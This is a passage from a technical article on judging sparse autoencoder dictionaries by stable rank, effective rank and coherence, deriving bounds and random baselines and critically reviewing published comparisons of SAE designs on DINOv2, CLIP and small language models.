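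The stable rank is always the lowest of the three numbers, the version with squares is in the middle, and Roy and Vetterli's effective rank is the highest. Let $q_i$ be the share of the total squared length along direction *i*, and let $q_1$ be the largest share. The logarithm of the stable rank is $\log(1/q_1)$. The logarithm of the version with squares is the entropy of the shares, which is a weighted average of all the $\log(1/q_i)$ and so is at least $\log(1/q_1)$. Roy and Vetterli's effective rank uses the square roots of the shares, rescaled to sum to 1, which are more even and so have higher entropy.

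*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports an effective rank based on the eigenvalues of a co-activation matrix, so it depends on how the SAE uses its features, not on the directions of its atoms.

An overcomplete dictionary has at most *d* non-zero singular values, so neither its stable rank nor its effective rank can exceed *d*, which is less than the number of atoms. Fel and colleagues write the entropy as a sum over all the atoms and interpret an effective rank close to the number of atoms as a sign that all atoms are equally important, although a proposition in the same paper gives *d* as the limit on the rank of their own dictionaries. For 3,840 atoms in 768 dimensions, an effective rank of 700 would be 91% of the maximum but only 18% of the number of atoms. Even an effective rank of *d* wouldn't show that the atoms are equally important, because each singular value corresponds to a direction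 in the activation space rather than to a particular atom.

### Three dictionaries in the plane

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be perpendicular atoms of length 1. Small dictionaries in the plane they span are enough to show that stable rank, effective rank and coherence measure different things.

| Atoms | Squared singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines 60° apart | 1.5, 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
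| $e_1, e_1, e_2$ | 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.97 | 1 |
| $e_1, e_1, e_2, e_2$ | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The three lines have no duplicates and spread their squared length evenly over the plane, so both ranks reach their ceiling of 2. Adding a second copy of $e_1$ to a perpendicular pair lowers the stable rank to 1.5, because two thirds of the squared length now lies along one direction. The effective rank hardly moves. (With squared singular values, it would be 1.89.)

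In the last dictionary every atom appears twice, and both ranks are back at 2. It scores the same as the three lines on both measures, and better than the dictionary with only one duplicate. Deleting one copy of $e_2$ would lower the stable rank to 1.5, and then deleting one copy of $e_1$ would raise it to 2 again. Ipsen and Saibaba show that deleting a column can raise the stable rank, which is impossible for ordinary rank.

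### Copying every atom

The last dictionary is an instance of a general rule. Put two copies of *D* side by side to form $D' = [D \; D]$. Then

$$D'D'^\top = DD^\top + DD^\top = 2DD^\top$$

Duplicating every atom in a dictionary multiplies every singular value by $\sqrt{2}$. Stable rank and effective rank depend only on the ratios between singular values, so neither changes. Coherence becomes 1 because each atom has an identical copy. With more copies, both ranks still stay the same and coherence is still 1, provided that every atom has the same number of copies.

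Stable rank and effective rank can both miss extensive duplication. If a dictionary contains five copies of each of 768 perpendicular atoms in 768 dimensions, both ranks are 768, the highest possible value, even though four fifths of its 3,840 atoms are duplicates.

Duplication lowers the ranks only when it is uneven. If one of the 768 perpendicular atoms appears a hundred times and the others appear once, the singular values are the same as if that atom appeared once with length 10. The stable rank is again about 8.7, and the effective rank is 754. So stable rank can detect a large cluster of copies in one direction, while effective rank barely changes.

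Even a drop in stable rank isn't specific to duplicates. Suppose 3,840 distinct atoms are spread so evenly over 768 dimensions that every squared singular value is 5. Adding a copy of one atom raises the largest squared singular value to 6, and the stable rank falls from 768 to 3841/6, or 640. But adding a completely new atom, far from all the others, would have exactly the same effect, because all directions were equally strong beforehand. Stable rank responds to imbalance between directions, whether or not copies cause it. (One atom would matter less in a trained dictionary, where the singular values are already uneven.)

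### A small component shared by all atoms

The two ranks differ most when every atom leans slightly in one common direction. Let *u* be that direction, with length 1, and write each atom as

$$D_i = a\,u + \sqrt{1 - a^2}\;v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to *u*, and *a* is each atom's cosine with *u*. If the $v_i$ average to zero and spread evenly over the remaining *d* − 1 dimensions, the squared singular value is $ma^2$ along *u* and $m(1-a^2)/(d-1)$ along every direction perpendicular to *u*. As long as $a^2$ is at least $1/d$, *u* has the largest singular value and the stable rank is $1/a^2$.

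In 768 dimensions, the two ranks are:

| Cosine with the shared direction | Share of squared length | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 100 | 767 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1 | 757 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4 | 740 |

Without the shared component, the stable rank and effective rank would both be about 768. A cosine of 0.3 reduces the stable rank to 11 but reduces the effective rank by only about 1%. Stable rank falls so far because it is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Effective rank depends on all 768 singular values, and the largest is only about 1% of their sum.

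The atoms with stable rank 11 have an average pairwise cosine of only 0.09, so they are not copies of about eleven directions. Removing their component along *u* and rescaling them to length 1 would raise the stable rank to 767. A researcher could easily run the same test on a real dictionary with a low stable rank, though plotting the singular values would be more informative. Fel and colleagues report one dictionary, from a factorization method that isn't an SAE, with a stable rank of 5.38 and an effective rank of 186. A shared component could account for part of that gap, but so could any other sharp fall from the first singular value to the rest.

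### How low stable rank forces coherence up

In the last example, the average cosine between atoms was $a^2$, the inverse of the stable rank. This suggests that a low stable rank sets a lower bound on coherence. Let *s* be the stable rank of *m* atoms of length 1, and let $\mu$ be their coherence. A short proof starts by summing the squares of all the entries in the Gram matrix.

The *m* diagonal entries contribute 1 each. The other $m(m-1)$ entries contribute at most $\mu^2$ each. The same sum also equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which is $\sigma_1^4 + \dots + \sigma_d^4$. This is at least $\sigma_1^4$, and since $\sigma_1^2 = m/s$,

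$$\frac{m^2}{s^2} \le m + m(m-1)\mu^2$$

Rearranging gives

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m/s^2 - 1}{m - 1}}$$

When *m* is much larger than $s^2$, the right-hand side is close to $1/s$. For 3,840 atoms, coherence must be at least 0.2 with a stable rank of 5 and at least 0.099 with a stable rank of 10. Effective rank is never below stable rank, so a low effective rank also raises the minimum coherence, but this lower bound, about 1 divided by the effective rank, is weaker than the one from stable rank.

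This form of the bound is useless once *s* exceeds $\sqrt{m}$, which is about 62 here, because the number under the root becomes negative. The proof discarded every singular value except the first. The other squared singular values add up to $m - m/s$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Keeping that contribution gives, for large *m*,

$$\mu^2 \gtrsim \frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{(1 - 1/s)^2}{d - 1}$$

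The second term reflects the crowding that any overcomplete dictionary has. When $s = d$, the exact version of this inequality is the Welch bound. The two terms are about equal when the stable rank is near $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 28 in 768 dimensions. When the stable rank is well above that, it adds almost no information about the dictionary's coherence beyond what the dictionary's size already implies.

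Fel and colleagues want both stable rank and coherence to be low, but the bound limits how low both can be at the same time. For example, a large dictionary can't have a stable rank of 5 and a coherence of 0.1.

There is no bound in the other direction, since a dictionary in which every atom appears twice can have the highest possible stable rank and a coherence of 1. The singular values determine the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix, and so the average squared cosine between atoms, but not how the similarity is distributed among the pairs. In the plane, the average squared entry of the Gram matrix is 0.5 both for the three lines and for $e_1, e_1, e_2, e_2$. Every pair of the three lines has a squared cosine of 0.25, while in the other dictionary two of the six pairs are identical and the other four are perpendicular.

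## What random and evenly spread dictionaries would score

A coherence of 0.7 or a stable rank of 140 means little unless we know what other dictionaries of the same size would score. Two useful reference points are a dictionary whose atoms are spread as evenly as possible and one whose atoms point in random directions. For 2,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, the coherence is at least 0.028 however the atoms are arranged, and about 0.18 if their directions are random.

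### The Welch bound

Welch published the lower limit on coherence in 1974, for communication signals that receivers must tell apart. The proof that Strohmer and Heath outline in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* starts, like the earlier proof about stable rank, from the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix, which is also the sum of its squared eigenvalues. At most *d* eigenvalues are non-zero and they add up to *m*, so the sum of their squares is smallest when all *d* of them equal $m/d$:

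$$\sum_{i,j} \langle D_i, D_j\rangle^2 \ge d\left(\frac{m}{d}\right)^2 = \frac{m^2}{d}$$

The diagonal entries contribute *m* to this sum. That leaves at least $m^2/d - m$ for the $m(m-1)$ entries off the diagonal, so the average squared cosine between different atoms is at least $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$. The largest squared cosine can't be below the average, which gives the Welch bound:

$$\mu(D) \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

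For 2,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, the fraction is 1,232/1,535,232, or 0.00080, and its square root is 0.028. At least one pair of atoms in any dictionary of this size is therefore at least 1.6° from perpendicular. Adding atoms raises the bound only slightly, because it never exceeds $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 in 768 dimensions.

In *Dataless Model Selection with the Deep Frame Potential*, Murdock and Lucey (2020) compare network designs by an average of the inner products between atoms. This average is a lower bound on coherence, again because an average can't exceed a maximum.

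### Grassmannian frames

A Grassmannian frame is a dictionary with the lowest coherence possible for its size. It is named after the Grassmannian, a geometric space whose points are lines or higher-dimensional subspaces. Jasper, King and Mixon explain in *Game of Sloanes* (2019) that minimising coherence is equivalent to spreading out the lines that the atoms span. The definition of coherence takes the absolute value because an atom and its negative span the same line.

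A Grassmannian frame doesn't always reach the Welch bound. Strohmer and Heath show that equality requires all the non-zero singular values to be equal and every pair of atoms to have the same absolute cosine. The three lines 60° apart from the previous section meet both conditions, and their coherence of 0.5 equals the bound for three atoms in two dimensions. In real spaces, equality is impossible when *m* exceeds $d(d+1)/2$, which is 3 atoms in two dimensions and 295,296 in 768 dimensions. The toy model's pentagon has five atoms in the plane, so it is over the limit. Its coherence of 0.81 is the lowest possible for five atoms in the plane, but the Welch bound is 0.61.

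A dictionary under the limit may still be unable to reach the Welch bound. For five atoms in three dimensions the bound is 0.41, but Strohmer and Heath report that the best arrangement has coherence 0.45. Five of the six long diagonals of an icosahedron form such an arrangement. Their squared singular values are 2, 2 and 1, so their stable rank is 2.5, less than the maximum of 3, even though their coherence is the lowest possible.

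For large dictionaries, researchers have to search numerically for low-coherence arrangements. Massion and Massart (2025), in *Grassmannian Frame Computation via Accelerated Alternating Projections*, choose a target coherence and alternate between two corrections to the Gram matrix. One caps the size of every off-diagonal entry at the target, and the other replaces the matrix with the nearest one that *d*-dimensional atoms could produce. The algorithm lowers the target when the corrections converge and raises it when they stall.

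The gap between the lowest coherence found and the known lower bound grows with the number of atoms per dimension. In 64 dimensions, Massion and Massart reached a coherence of 0.096 with 128 atoms, compared with a lower bound of 0.089. With 640 atoms, they reached 0.167, compared with a bound of 0.119. Nobody knows how much of the gap better algorithms could close, because the true minimum may be well above the bound.

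### Random atoms

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the limiting distributions of the angles between random directions, including the most extreme angles. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011) derives the corresponding limits for coherence. The values below are calculated from standard approximations for large random matrices and are not published measurements.

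A random dictionary of 2,000 atoms in 768 dimensions should have a coherence of about 0.18. The cosine between two random atoms is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. The dictionary has 1,999,000 pairs of atoms, so the largest absolute cosine should be near the level that only one pair in two million exceeds, which is about 5 standard deviations from zero.

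The random dictionary's coherence is more than six times the Welch bound, but its typical pair is hardly more similar than in an ideal dictionary. The root-mean-square cosine is 0.036, only 27% above the bound. Most of the difference in coherence comes from a few pairs that are unusually similar by chance.

A coherence of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from zero, so chance can't explain it if all directions are equally likely. The typical atom's nearest neighbour has a signed cosine of only about 0.12.

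**Stable rank.** The largest singular value of a random dictionary is close to $1 + \sqrt{m/d}$. For 2,000 atoms it is 2.61, and its square is 6.83. Since the stable rank is *m* divided by this square,

$$\mathrm{sr}(D) \approx \frac{m}{\big(1 + \sqrt{m/d}\big)^2} = \frac{d}{\big(1 + \sqrt{d/m}\big)^2} = \frac{768}{(1 + 0.62)^2} \approx 293$$

For random atoms, the average squared singular value is 2.60, and the largest is 2.6 times that average. This imbalance arises purely by chance and lowers the stable rank to 38% of its maximum.

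**Effective rank.** The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how the singular values of a large random matrix are distributed. Let *s* be a singular value divided by the root mean square of all 768, and let $\mathbb{E}$ denote an average over them. The definition of effective rank then becomes

$$\mathrm{erank}(D) = d \; \mathbb{E}[s] \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathbb{E}[s \log s]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}\right)$$

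Numerical integration gives 0.949 for $\mathbb{E}[s]$ and 0.0037 for $\mathbb{E}[s \log s]$, so the effective rank is about 726. The version that uses squared singular values would give about 634.

The same calculations for two other dictionary sizes, both in 768 dimensions, show how the reference points move:

| Atoms | Welch bound | Random coherence | Random stable rank | Random effective rank |
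|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.028 | 0.18 | 293 | 726 |
| 3,840 | 0.032 | 0.19 | 367 | 748 |
| 32,000 | 0.036 | 0.21 | 576 | 766 |

Effective rank is close to its ceiling of 768 for all three random dictionaries, so the ceiling is a reasonable reference point for it. The ceiling is a poor reference point for stable rank, because the random value rises with the number of atoms. A stable rank of 140 is about half the random value for 2,000 atoms but only a quarter of it for 32,000, so a larger SAE with that stable rank would be further from random than a smaller one.

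### A trained dictionary beside both baselines

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, compared a trained dictionary with a random one and an approximate Grassmannian frame. They trained an SAE with 32,000 atoms on 768-dimensional DINOv2 activations from 1.4 million images. On average, eight features were active for each token, usually an image patch. The SAE explained over 88% of the variance in the activations.

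Fel, Wang and colleagues used an archetypal SAE, in which every atom must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In practice, they took these averages over 128,000 cluster centres computed from the activations. They chose this design because ordinary SAEs learn different atoms from one training run to the next.

Their random baseline was a set of Gaussian vectors scaled to length 1. For the Grassmannian frame, they adapted Massion and Massart's algorithm to run on a GPU. It took six hours and reached a coherence of 0.066, which is 1.85 times the Welch bound for this size. Massion and Massart's own frame of 2,880 atoms in 64 dimensions, which has a similar number of atoms per dimension, reached 1.88 times the Welch bound, so the result looks typical of the algorithm.

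The trained dictionary was less evenly spread than either baseline. Its distribution of pairwise inner products had a flatter peak and heavier tails. Most atoms were only weakly similar, but a noticeable fraction formed tight clusters. Training started from random atoms and moved them further from a Grassmannian frame.

The singular values also fell off faster than in either baseline, which implies a lower effective rank and shows that the atoms are much more concentrated in some directions than in others. Fel, Wang and colleagues conclude that the dictionary spans a low-dimensional subspace, but the fast fall alone doesn't establish that, because many small singular values can still correspond to hundreds of directions that some atoms use.

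Some pairs of atoms were nearly opposite and appeared to have opposite meanings, such as left and right, white and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. Because this SAE's coefficients can't be negative, neither atom in such a pair is redundant, so a coherence close to 1 would not be evidence of duplication here.

Fel, Wang and colleagues also tested whether atoms that are active together point in similar directions. For every pair, they compared the atoms' inner product with their co-activation, measured by multiplying the two features' coefficients on each token and summing the products. The correlation was 0.28, so similarity in direction accounted for only 8% of the variation in co-activation. Two atoms being nearly parallel is therefore only weak evidence that the SAE uses them together.

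They suggest that some positive correlation may be built into any method that reconstructs data linearly. The sum of each pair's co-activation times its inner product is the total squared length of the reconstructions, which must be positive. This argument isn't conclusive, because the sum includes each atom paired with itself. Those terms are always positive, so the terms for distinct atoms could still add up to a negative number.

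Another comparison, by Fel, Wang and colleagues, used random atoms from the same dictionary as the baseline. For each of three tasks (classification, segmentation and depth estimation), they selected the 100 atoms that mattered most to a linear readout trained for the task. These atoms were more similar to one another than the random atoms were, and their singular values fell off faster, especially for segmentation and depth. The selection itself could produce some of this similarity. An atom scores highly when it aligns with the readout's weights, so if the readout has few outputs, the top atoms will tend to align with the same few directions.

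### Uneven variance in the data

Fel, Wang and colleagues take the clusters, opposite pairs and uneven singular values as signs that sparse sums of nearly perpendicular directions don't fully describe DINOv2. They propose that activations are instead sums of several weighted averages, each taken over a small set of landmark points. But they also mention that the singular values could be uneven simply because the activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

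Minimising the reconstruction loss would then tend to place more atoms along directions with high variance. Suppose the activations have a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along another. Ignoring the first direction would add 9 to the average squared error, while ignoring the second would add only 1. An SAE with a limited number of active features can therefore reduce its loss more by describing the first direction in detail. In a footnote, Fel, Wang and colleagues speculate that the network's last normalisation layer causes the uneven variance by stretching the activations by different amounts along different axes.

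If the activations varied equally in 50 of the 768 dimensions and not at all in the others, 2,000 atoms drawn at random from those 50 dimensions would have a coherence of about 0.64, a stable rank of about 37 and an effective rank of about 50. Compared with the random baseline of 0.18, 293 and 726, these values would look like severe redundancy, even though the atoms are spread at random over all the directions in which the activations vary. Real activations are less extreme because their variance usually tapers off gradually, but the example shows that low rank can reflect the data rather than a fault in training.

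The archetypal design gives the data a second way to shape the dictionary, in addition to the loss. Its atoms are averages of activations, so they inherit the data's uneven variance even if the loss doesn't encourage it. If the activations have a large mean, many atoms will also share a component along it, which could reduce the stable rank sharply. The nearly opposite pairs show that not every atom points in a similar direction, but the remaining atoms could still share a component.

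Neither of the study's baselines can test this explanation, because both spread their atoms over all 768 dimensions without regard to the data. A better control would be a random dictionary that matches the data's covariance, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. A researcher could draw 32,000 Gaussian vectors with this covariance, scale them to length 1 and compute the same measures. If the trained dictionary had similar singular values, uneven variance would be enough to explain its low rank. If it had a much lower rank or more tight clusters, something else would have to explain the difference. For an archetypal SAE, random weighted averages of the same 128,000 cluster centres would be an even fairer comparison.

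Training may concentrate atoms in the high-variance directions more than in proportion to their variance, and comparison with the matched dictionary would then wrongly suggest some other cause. Retraining the SAE on whitened activations, which are linearly transformed to have equal variance in every direction, would test the cause more directly. If uneven variance is responsible, the new dictionary's singular values should be much more even. However, whitening also amplifies directions that may contain mostly noise, so the SAE may learn different features.

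Uneven variance would help explain some of the observations, but near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.9 and nearly opposite atoms would still need another explanation unless one or two directions held most of the variance. In the 50-dimensional example, a random dictionary would rarely contain a pair with cosine above 0.7 or below −0.7.

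## Measured values across sparse autoencoder designs

Fel and colleagues computed stable rank, effective rank and coherence for six dictionaries of DINOv2 activations, along with each dictionary's stability across training runs. The stability score is the average cosine between paired atoms from two dictionaries trained with different random seeds, with the pairs chosen to make that average as high as possible. A score of 1 means that both runs found the same atoms, apart from sign, while two random dictionaries of 2,000 atoms in 768 dimensions would score about 0.12. The three most stable dictionaries were also the three most coherent, and they had by far the lowest stable ranks.

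### Atoms made from real activations

Fel and colleagues introduced the archetypal SAE because they attribute the instability of ordinary SAEs to the freedom to place atoms anywhere in the activation space. DINOv2 produces over 250 million activations from their training images, so they built the atoms from 32,000 cluster centres $c_j$.

The centres leave out the most extreme activations, which limits how well strict averages can reconstruct the data. The relaxed archetypal SAE therefore adds a small free vector $\lambda_i$ to each average:

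$$D_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j + \lambda_i, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1, \quad \lVert \lambda_i \rVert_2 \le \delta$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ and the vectors $\lambda_i$, but the centres stay fixed. The constraint affects only the decoder, so it works with any SAE design. Fel and colleagues applied it to TopK SAEs.

Two of the six designs are variants of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) rather than SAEs. Standard NMF approximates a table of data as the product of two matrices with no negative entries. Activations can be negative, so Fel and colleagues used semi-NMF, which requires only the coefficients to be non-negative, and convex NMF, which also requires each atom to be a weighted average of activations.

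### Six dictionaries for one vision model

Every dictionary had 2,000 atoms, and the codes were 90% sparse, which means about 200 active atoms per activation. Fel and colleagues obtained these values:

| Design | Variance explained | Stable rank | Effective rank | Coherence | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.9% | 86.8 | 363 | 0.838 | 0.710 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 141.6 | 372 | 0.728 | 0.542 |
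| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 128.0 | 371 | 0.560 | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 5.38 | 186 | 0.999 | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 6.65 | 289 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 5.89 | 310 | 0.973 | 0.927 |

All six are less evenly spread than a random dictionary of this size, which would have a stable rank of about 293, an effective rank of about 726 and a coherence of about 0.18.

The TopK and relaxed archetypal dictionaries are the most informative to compare because they choose their active features the same way and reconstruct the data about equally well. Tying the atoms to the data, as the relaxed archetypal design does, raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93 and coherence from 0.73 to 0.97. It cut the stable rank by a factor of 24 but the effective rank by only a sixth.

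TopK and JumpReLU are almost identical in stability and effective rank, but their coherences are 0.73 and 0.56. Since a single pair of atoms determines coherence, this gap could disappear in another training run. The ReLU dictionary has the highest coherence of the three ordinary SAEs. That fits the earlier observation that its sparsity penalty doesn't discourage parallel duplicates, though one pair of atoms is weak evidence.

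### One strong direction and a long tail

The relaxed archetypal dictionary has a stable rank of 5.89, so its strongest direction accounts for 17% of its total squared length, compared with only 0.7% in the TopK dictionary. Its effective rank is 310, so its atoms still spread over hundreds of other directions.

A component shared by all the atoms would produce this pattern. Suppose every atom in the TopK dictionary gained a cosine of 0.41 with one new direction. That direction would hold 17% of the squared length, so the stable rank would fall from 142 to about 6, but the effective rank would fall only from 372 to between 350 and 362. One shared component could explain nearly all the difference in stable rank, and a slightly less even spread over the other directions could explain the remaining difference in effective rank.

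Fel and colleagues standardized the data element by element, which normally includes subtracting each coordinate's mean. If they did this, the average activation was zero, so the atoms had no mean to inherit. Otherwise, the mean of the activations would be an obvious candidate, because averages of activations inherit it.

The atoms could still share a component, because the cluster centres needn't average to zero even when the activations do. For example, if most image patches show similar plain background, a few centres are enough to describe them. Most of the 32,000 centres would then describe the rarer, more varied patches, and could lie mainly on the opposite side of the origin from the background.

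A strong direction doesn't require all atoms to share a component with the same sign. The singular values could be the same if half the atoms had positive components along that direction and half had negative ones. Fel and colleagues' negative interference score gives a hint about which is true. It grows when atoms with negative inner products are active together and partly cancel. The score was 136 for TopK, 0.012 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, and below 0.01 for both NMF variants. A component shared with the same sign would make most inner products positive and keep the score low. However, the score also depends on the size of the coefficients, and atoms with components of opposite sign might not be active together.

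Unequal atom lengths could also lower the stable rank. Fel and colleagues assume atoms of length 1 when they define coherence and stability, but they don't state this assumption for stable rank or effective rank, and their code for the archetypal dictionary doesn't rescale the atoms. If they computed the ranks from unscaled atoms, one atom about 20 times as long as the others would be enough to lower the stable rank to 6.

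Semi-NMF is harder to explain through the data. It has the lowest stable rank of the six, although its atoms can point anywhere.

### Near-parallel atoms and stability

With a stable rank near 6, some pair of atoms must have an absolute cosine of at least about 0.17. The measured coherences are 0.97 and above, so the dominant direction accounts for only a small part of them. Something else must make at least one pair of atoms in each of these dictionaries nearly parallel or nearly opposite.

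The cluster centres may explain why the relaxed archetypal SAE has nearly parallel atoms. With 32,000 centres for one model's activations, some are likely to describe almost the same kind of image patch. The atoms also stay close to real activations, with an average cosine of 0.94 to the nearest one, compared with 0.45 for TopK. Two atoms that are close to similar activations will be nearly parallel.

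Dead atoms are another possible source, because the reconstruction objective does not push an unused atom away from its neighbours. Fel and colleagues found that 2% of the relaxed archetypal atoms, 3% of the convex NMF atoms and 6% of the semi-NMF atoms were dead, but essentially none in the three ordinary SAEs. Near-parallel pairs might still be rare, since Fel and colleagues report low correlations between atoms in another archetypal dictionary on DINOv2.

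High coherence and high stability go together in this comparison, even among the ordinary SAEs, where the ReLU dictionary has the highest values of both. But neither has to cause the other. Tying atoms to the same cluster centres in every run would make the runs agree, and it would also produce near-parallel atoms if some centres are close together.

Initialisation may also contribute to the archetypal SAE's stability gain. In Fel and colleagues' published code, each of its atoms starts at its own cluster centre, in a fixed order. If all four runs in the stability test used the same centres, they began with identical dictionaries. An ordinary SAE usually starts from random atoms that differ between runs. Starting the TopK SAE from the same cluster centres would show how much of the gain comes from the constraint.

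Fel and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the distance between archetypal dictionaries learned from two similar datasets. This proof adds little to the case for stability, which depends on the experiments. Even when the datasets are identical, the limit is $2\sqrt{m}$ times the Frobenius norm of the data matrix, and any two archetypal dictionaries for the same data satisfy it, however different they are.

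### Whether the ranks should be high or low

Fel and colleagues prefer low ranks as a sign of structure, but only among dictionaries with comparable reconstruction. The NMF dictionaries don't qualify because they explain only 55% and 67% of the variance. The relaxed archetypal SAE is the only low-rank dictionary in the comparison that reconstructs the data about as well as TopK and JumpReLU.

Fel and colleagues cite stable rank and effective rank as evidence that the archetypal and NMF dictionaries have better structure. They also want coherence to be low, but it is higher in these dictionaries. They prove that the rank of an archetypal dictionary can't exceed the rank of the data, and suggest that this encourages structured solutions. But the proof concerns ordinary rank, which is nearly always at its maximum for real activations, and the free vectors in the relaxed version can raise the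 dictionary's rank above the limit.

Another of their experiments gives some evidence on whether low rank goes with better concepts. They made images by combining four objects from a set of 9 to 20, trained dictionaries with one atom per object, and checked how accurately the best single feature indicated whether each object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94%, TopK 81%, semi-NMF 83% and convex NMF 76%. If low rank made a dictionary good at separating concepts, the NMF variants should have done much better than TopK. But these dictionaries were far smaller than the ones with 2,000 atoms, and Fel and colleagues don't report their ranks.

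*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* treats high ranks as desirable because they indicate diverse concepts. The two papers differ on this even though they share two authors, Thomas Fel and Victor Boutin. The later paper starts from the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as many nearly perpendicular directions. If so, a dictionary confined to a few directions has probably missed most of the concepts.

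The models in that study, such as CLIP, place images and captions in a shared space. The study trained matching pursuit SAEs on six of these models, with eight atoms per dimension and about 20 active atoms per input. It compared them with aligned versions, which were trained with a small extra reward for using the same atoms on an image and its caption. For CLIP, the ordinary version explained 86% of the variance and the aligned version 84%, but the two organized the concepts very differently. Compared with atoms used for only images or only text, atoms used for both contributed about a third as much to the match between images and captions in the ordinary version, and over four times as much in the aligned version.

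Removing the atoms used for only images or only text from the aligned dictionaries had little effect on image-caption retrieval for most of the models. Those atoms captured details such as poor cropping in images and patterns of names in text. They make a dictionary more diverse, and someone studying how the model represents images might want to keep them. A few strong ones acted mainly as a constant offset for one type of input. If many atoms pointed partly in the direction of such an offset, they could lower the stable rank even without a hierarchy of concepts.

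The right rank for a dictionary is the rank of the concepts that the network uses. If those concepts point in random directions, a low-rank dictionary has distorted them, but if they share components because they belong to common categories, a high-rank dictionary may have missed that structure. The true concepts in real networks are unknown, so a preference for high or low rank can't serve as a general rule.

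### Near-duplicates and dead atoms under matched conditions

Factors other than design could affect the values Fel and colleagues report. They give the ranks and coherence for only one dictionary size and one level of sparsity, and they don't show how much the values vary between random seeds. They also standardized the activations, which could have changed the ranks, so dictionaries trained on raw activations might compare differently. Their codes were much less sparse than usual, with 200 of 2,000 atoms active.

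Choi and colleagues controlled for more of these factors. They trained seven designs on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, all with 768-dimensional activations. Each design had dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 atoms, with about 32, 64 or 128 active, and they repeated every combination with three seeds. They didn't report rank or coherence, but they did measure stability and the usable fraction, meaning the share of atoms that are neither dead nor near-duplicates. Averaged over all four models, the results were:

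| Design | Stability | Usable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 1.00 |

ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning), Choi and colleagues' own method, has no encoder and instead solves for each input's coefficients separately. Its results show that a dictionary can be stable without many near-duplicates. Matching pursuit had by far the most unusable atoms, and the ReLU design had more than TopK. Choi and colleagues found that near-duplicates were especially common in matching pursuit and ReLU, whereas the unusable atoms in TopK-based designs and iSAE were mostly dead atoms.

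Versions of ConSDL were trained without its two additions to test which parts prevent waste, using 12,288 atoms with about 128 active. One addition, refitting, recalculates the active coefficients without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. The other penalizes similarity between atoms that are active on the same input. The near-duplicate counts are averages over four thresholds, and none of the CLIP versions had dead atoms.

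| Version | CLIP: near-duplicates | CLIP: stability | Pythia: near-duplicates | Pythia: dead atoms | Pythia: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 9,270 | 0.84 | 2,144 | 9,767 | 0.29 |
| Refitting only | 5,564 | 0.85 | 3,191 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Similarity penalty only | 56 | 0.70 | 239 | 8,652 | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

On CLIP, the version with refitting alone was more stable than the full method, but near-duplicates had inflated its score. Choi and colleagues removed atoms until no near-duplicates remained at a threshold of 0.6. This removed 41% of the dictionary and lowered stability from 0.85 to 0.78, the same as for the full method. On Pythia, removing 29% of the atoms lowered stability from 0.84 to 0.79. Near-duplicates could also have raised the stability of the archetypal and NMF dictionaries, but an effect of this size would explain only a small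 part of the gap between 0.54 and 0.93.

Choi and colleagues can't answer that question directly. They tried to include the archetypal SAE but left it out because they couldn't get stable enough results from it under their conditions.

The same designs were more stable on the language models than on the vision models. TopK averaged 0.67 on CLIP and 0.73 on DINOv2, but 0.74 on Pythia and 0.77 on GPT-2. Matryoshka SAEs averaged 0.37 and 0.50 on the vision models and 0.62 and 0.65 on the language models. The cause may be the amount of training data rather than its type, because the language SAEs trained on 500 million activations, about twice as many as the CLIP SAEs. The differences are large enough that a design's stability score on one model is a poor guide to its stability on another.

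## Matching pursuit: coherent dictionaries without overlapping use

Near-duplicate atoms were especially common in the matching pursuit SAEs that Choi and colleagues trained, and the encoder is a likely cause. A standard encoder scores every feature once, so two nearly parallel atoms both respond to the same input, and training tends to push them apart. Matching pursuit rescores the atoms after each choice, which removes much of that pressure. Its dictionaries can therefore contain atoms that are nearly parallel but seldom active on the same input.

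### Two atoms and one input

Suppose two unit-length atoms $D_1$ and $D_2$ have a cosine of 0.9, and the input equals $D_1$. The correct coefficients are 1 and 0. If the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, the scores are 1 and 0.9. A TopK SAE with room for both features keeps both and reconstructs the input as $D_1 + 0.9\,D_2$. The extra $0.9\,D_2$ gives a squared error of 0.81, while the input's squared length is 1. This error would vanish if the atoms were perpendicular, so the reconstruction loss favors a smaller cosine between them.

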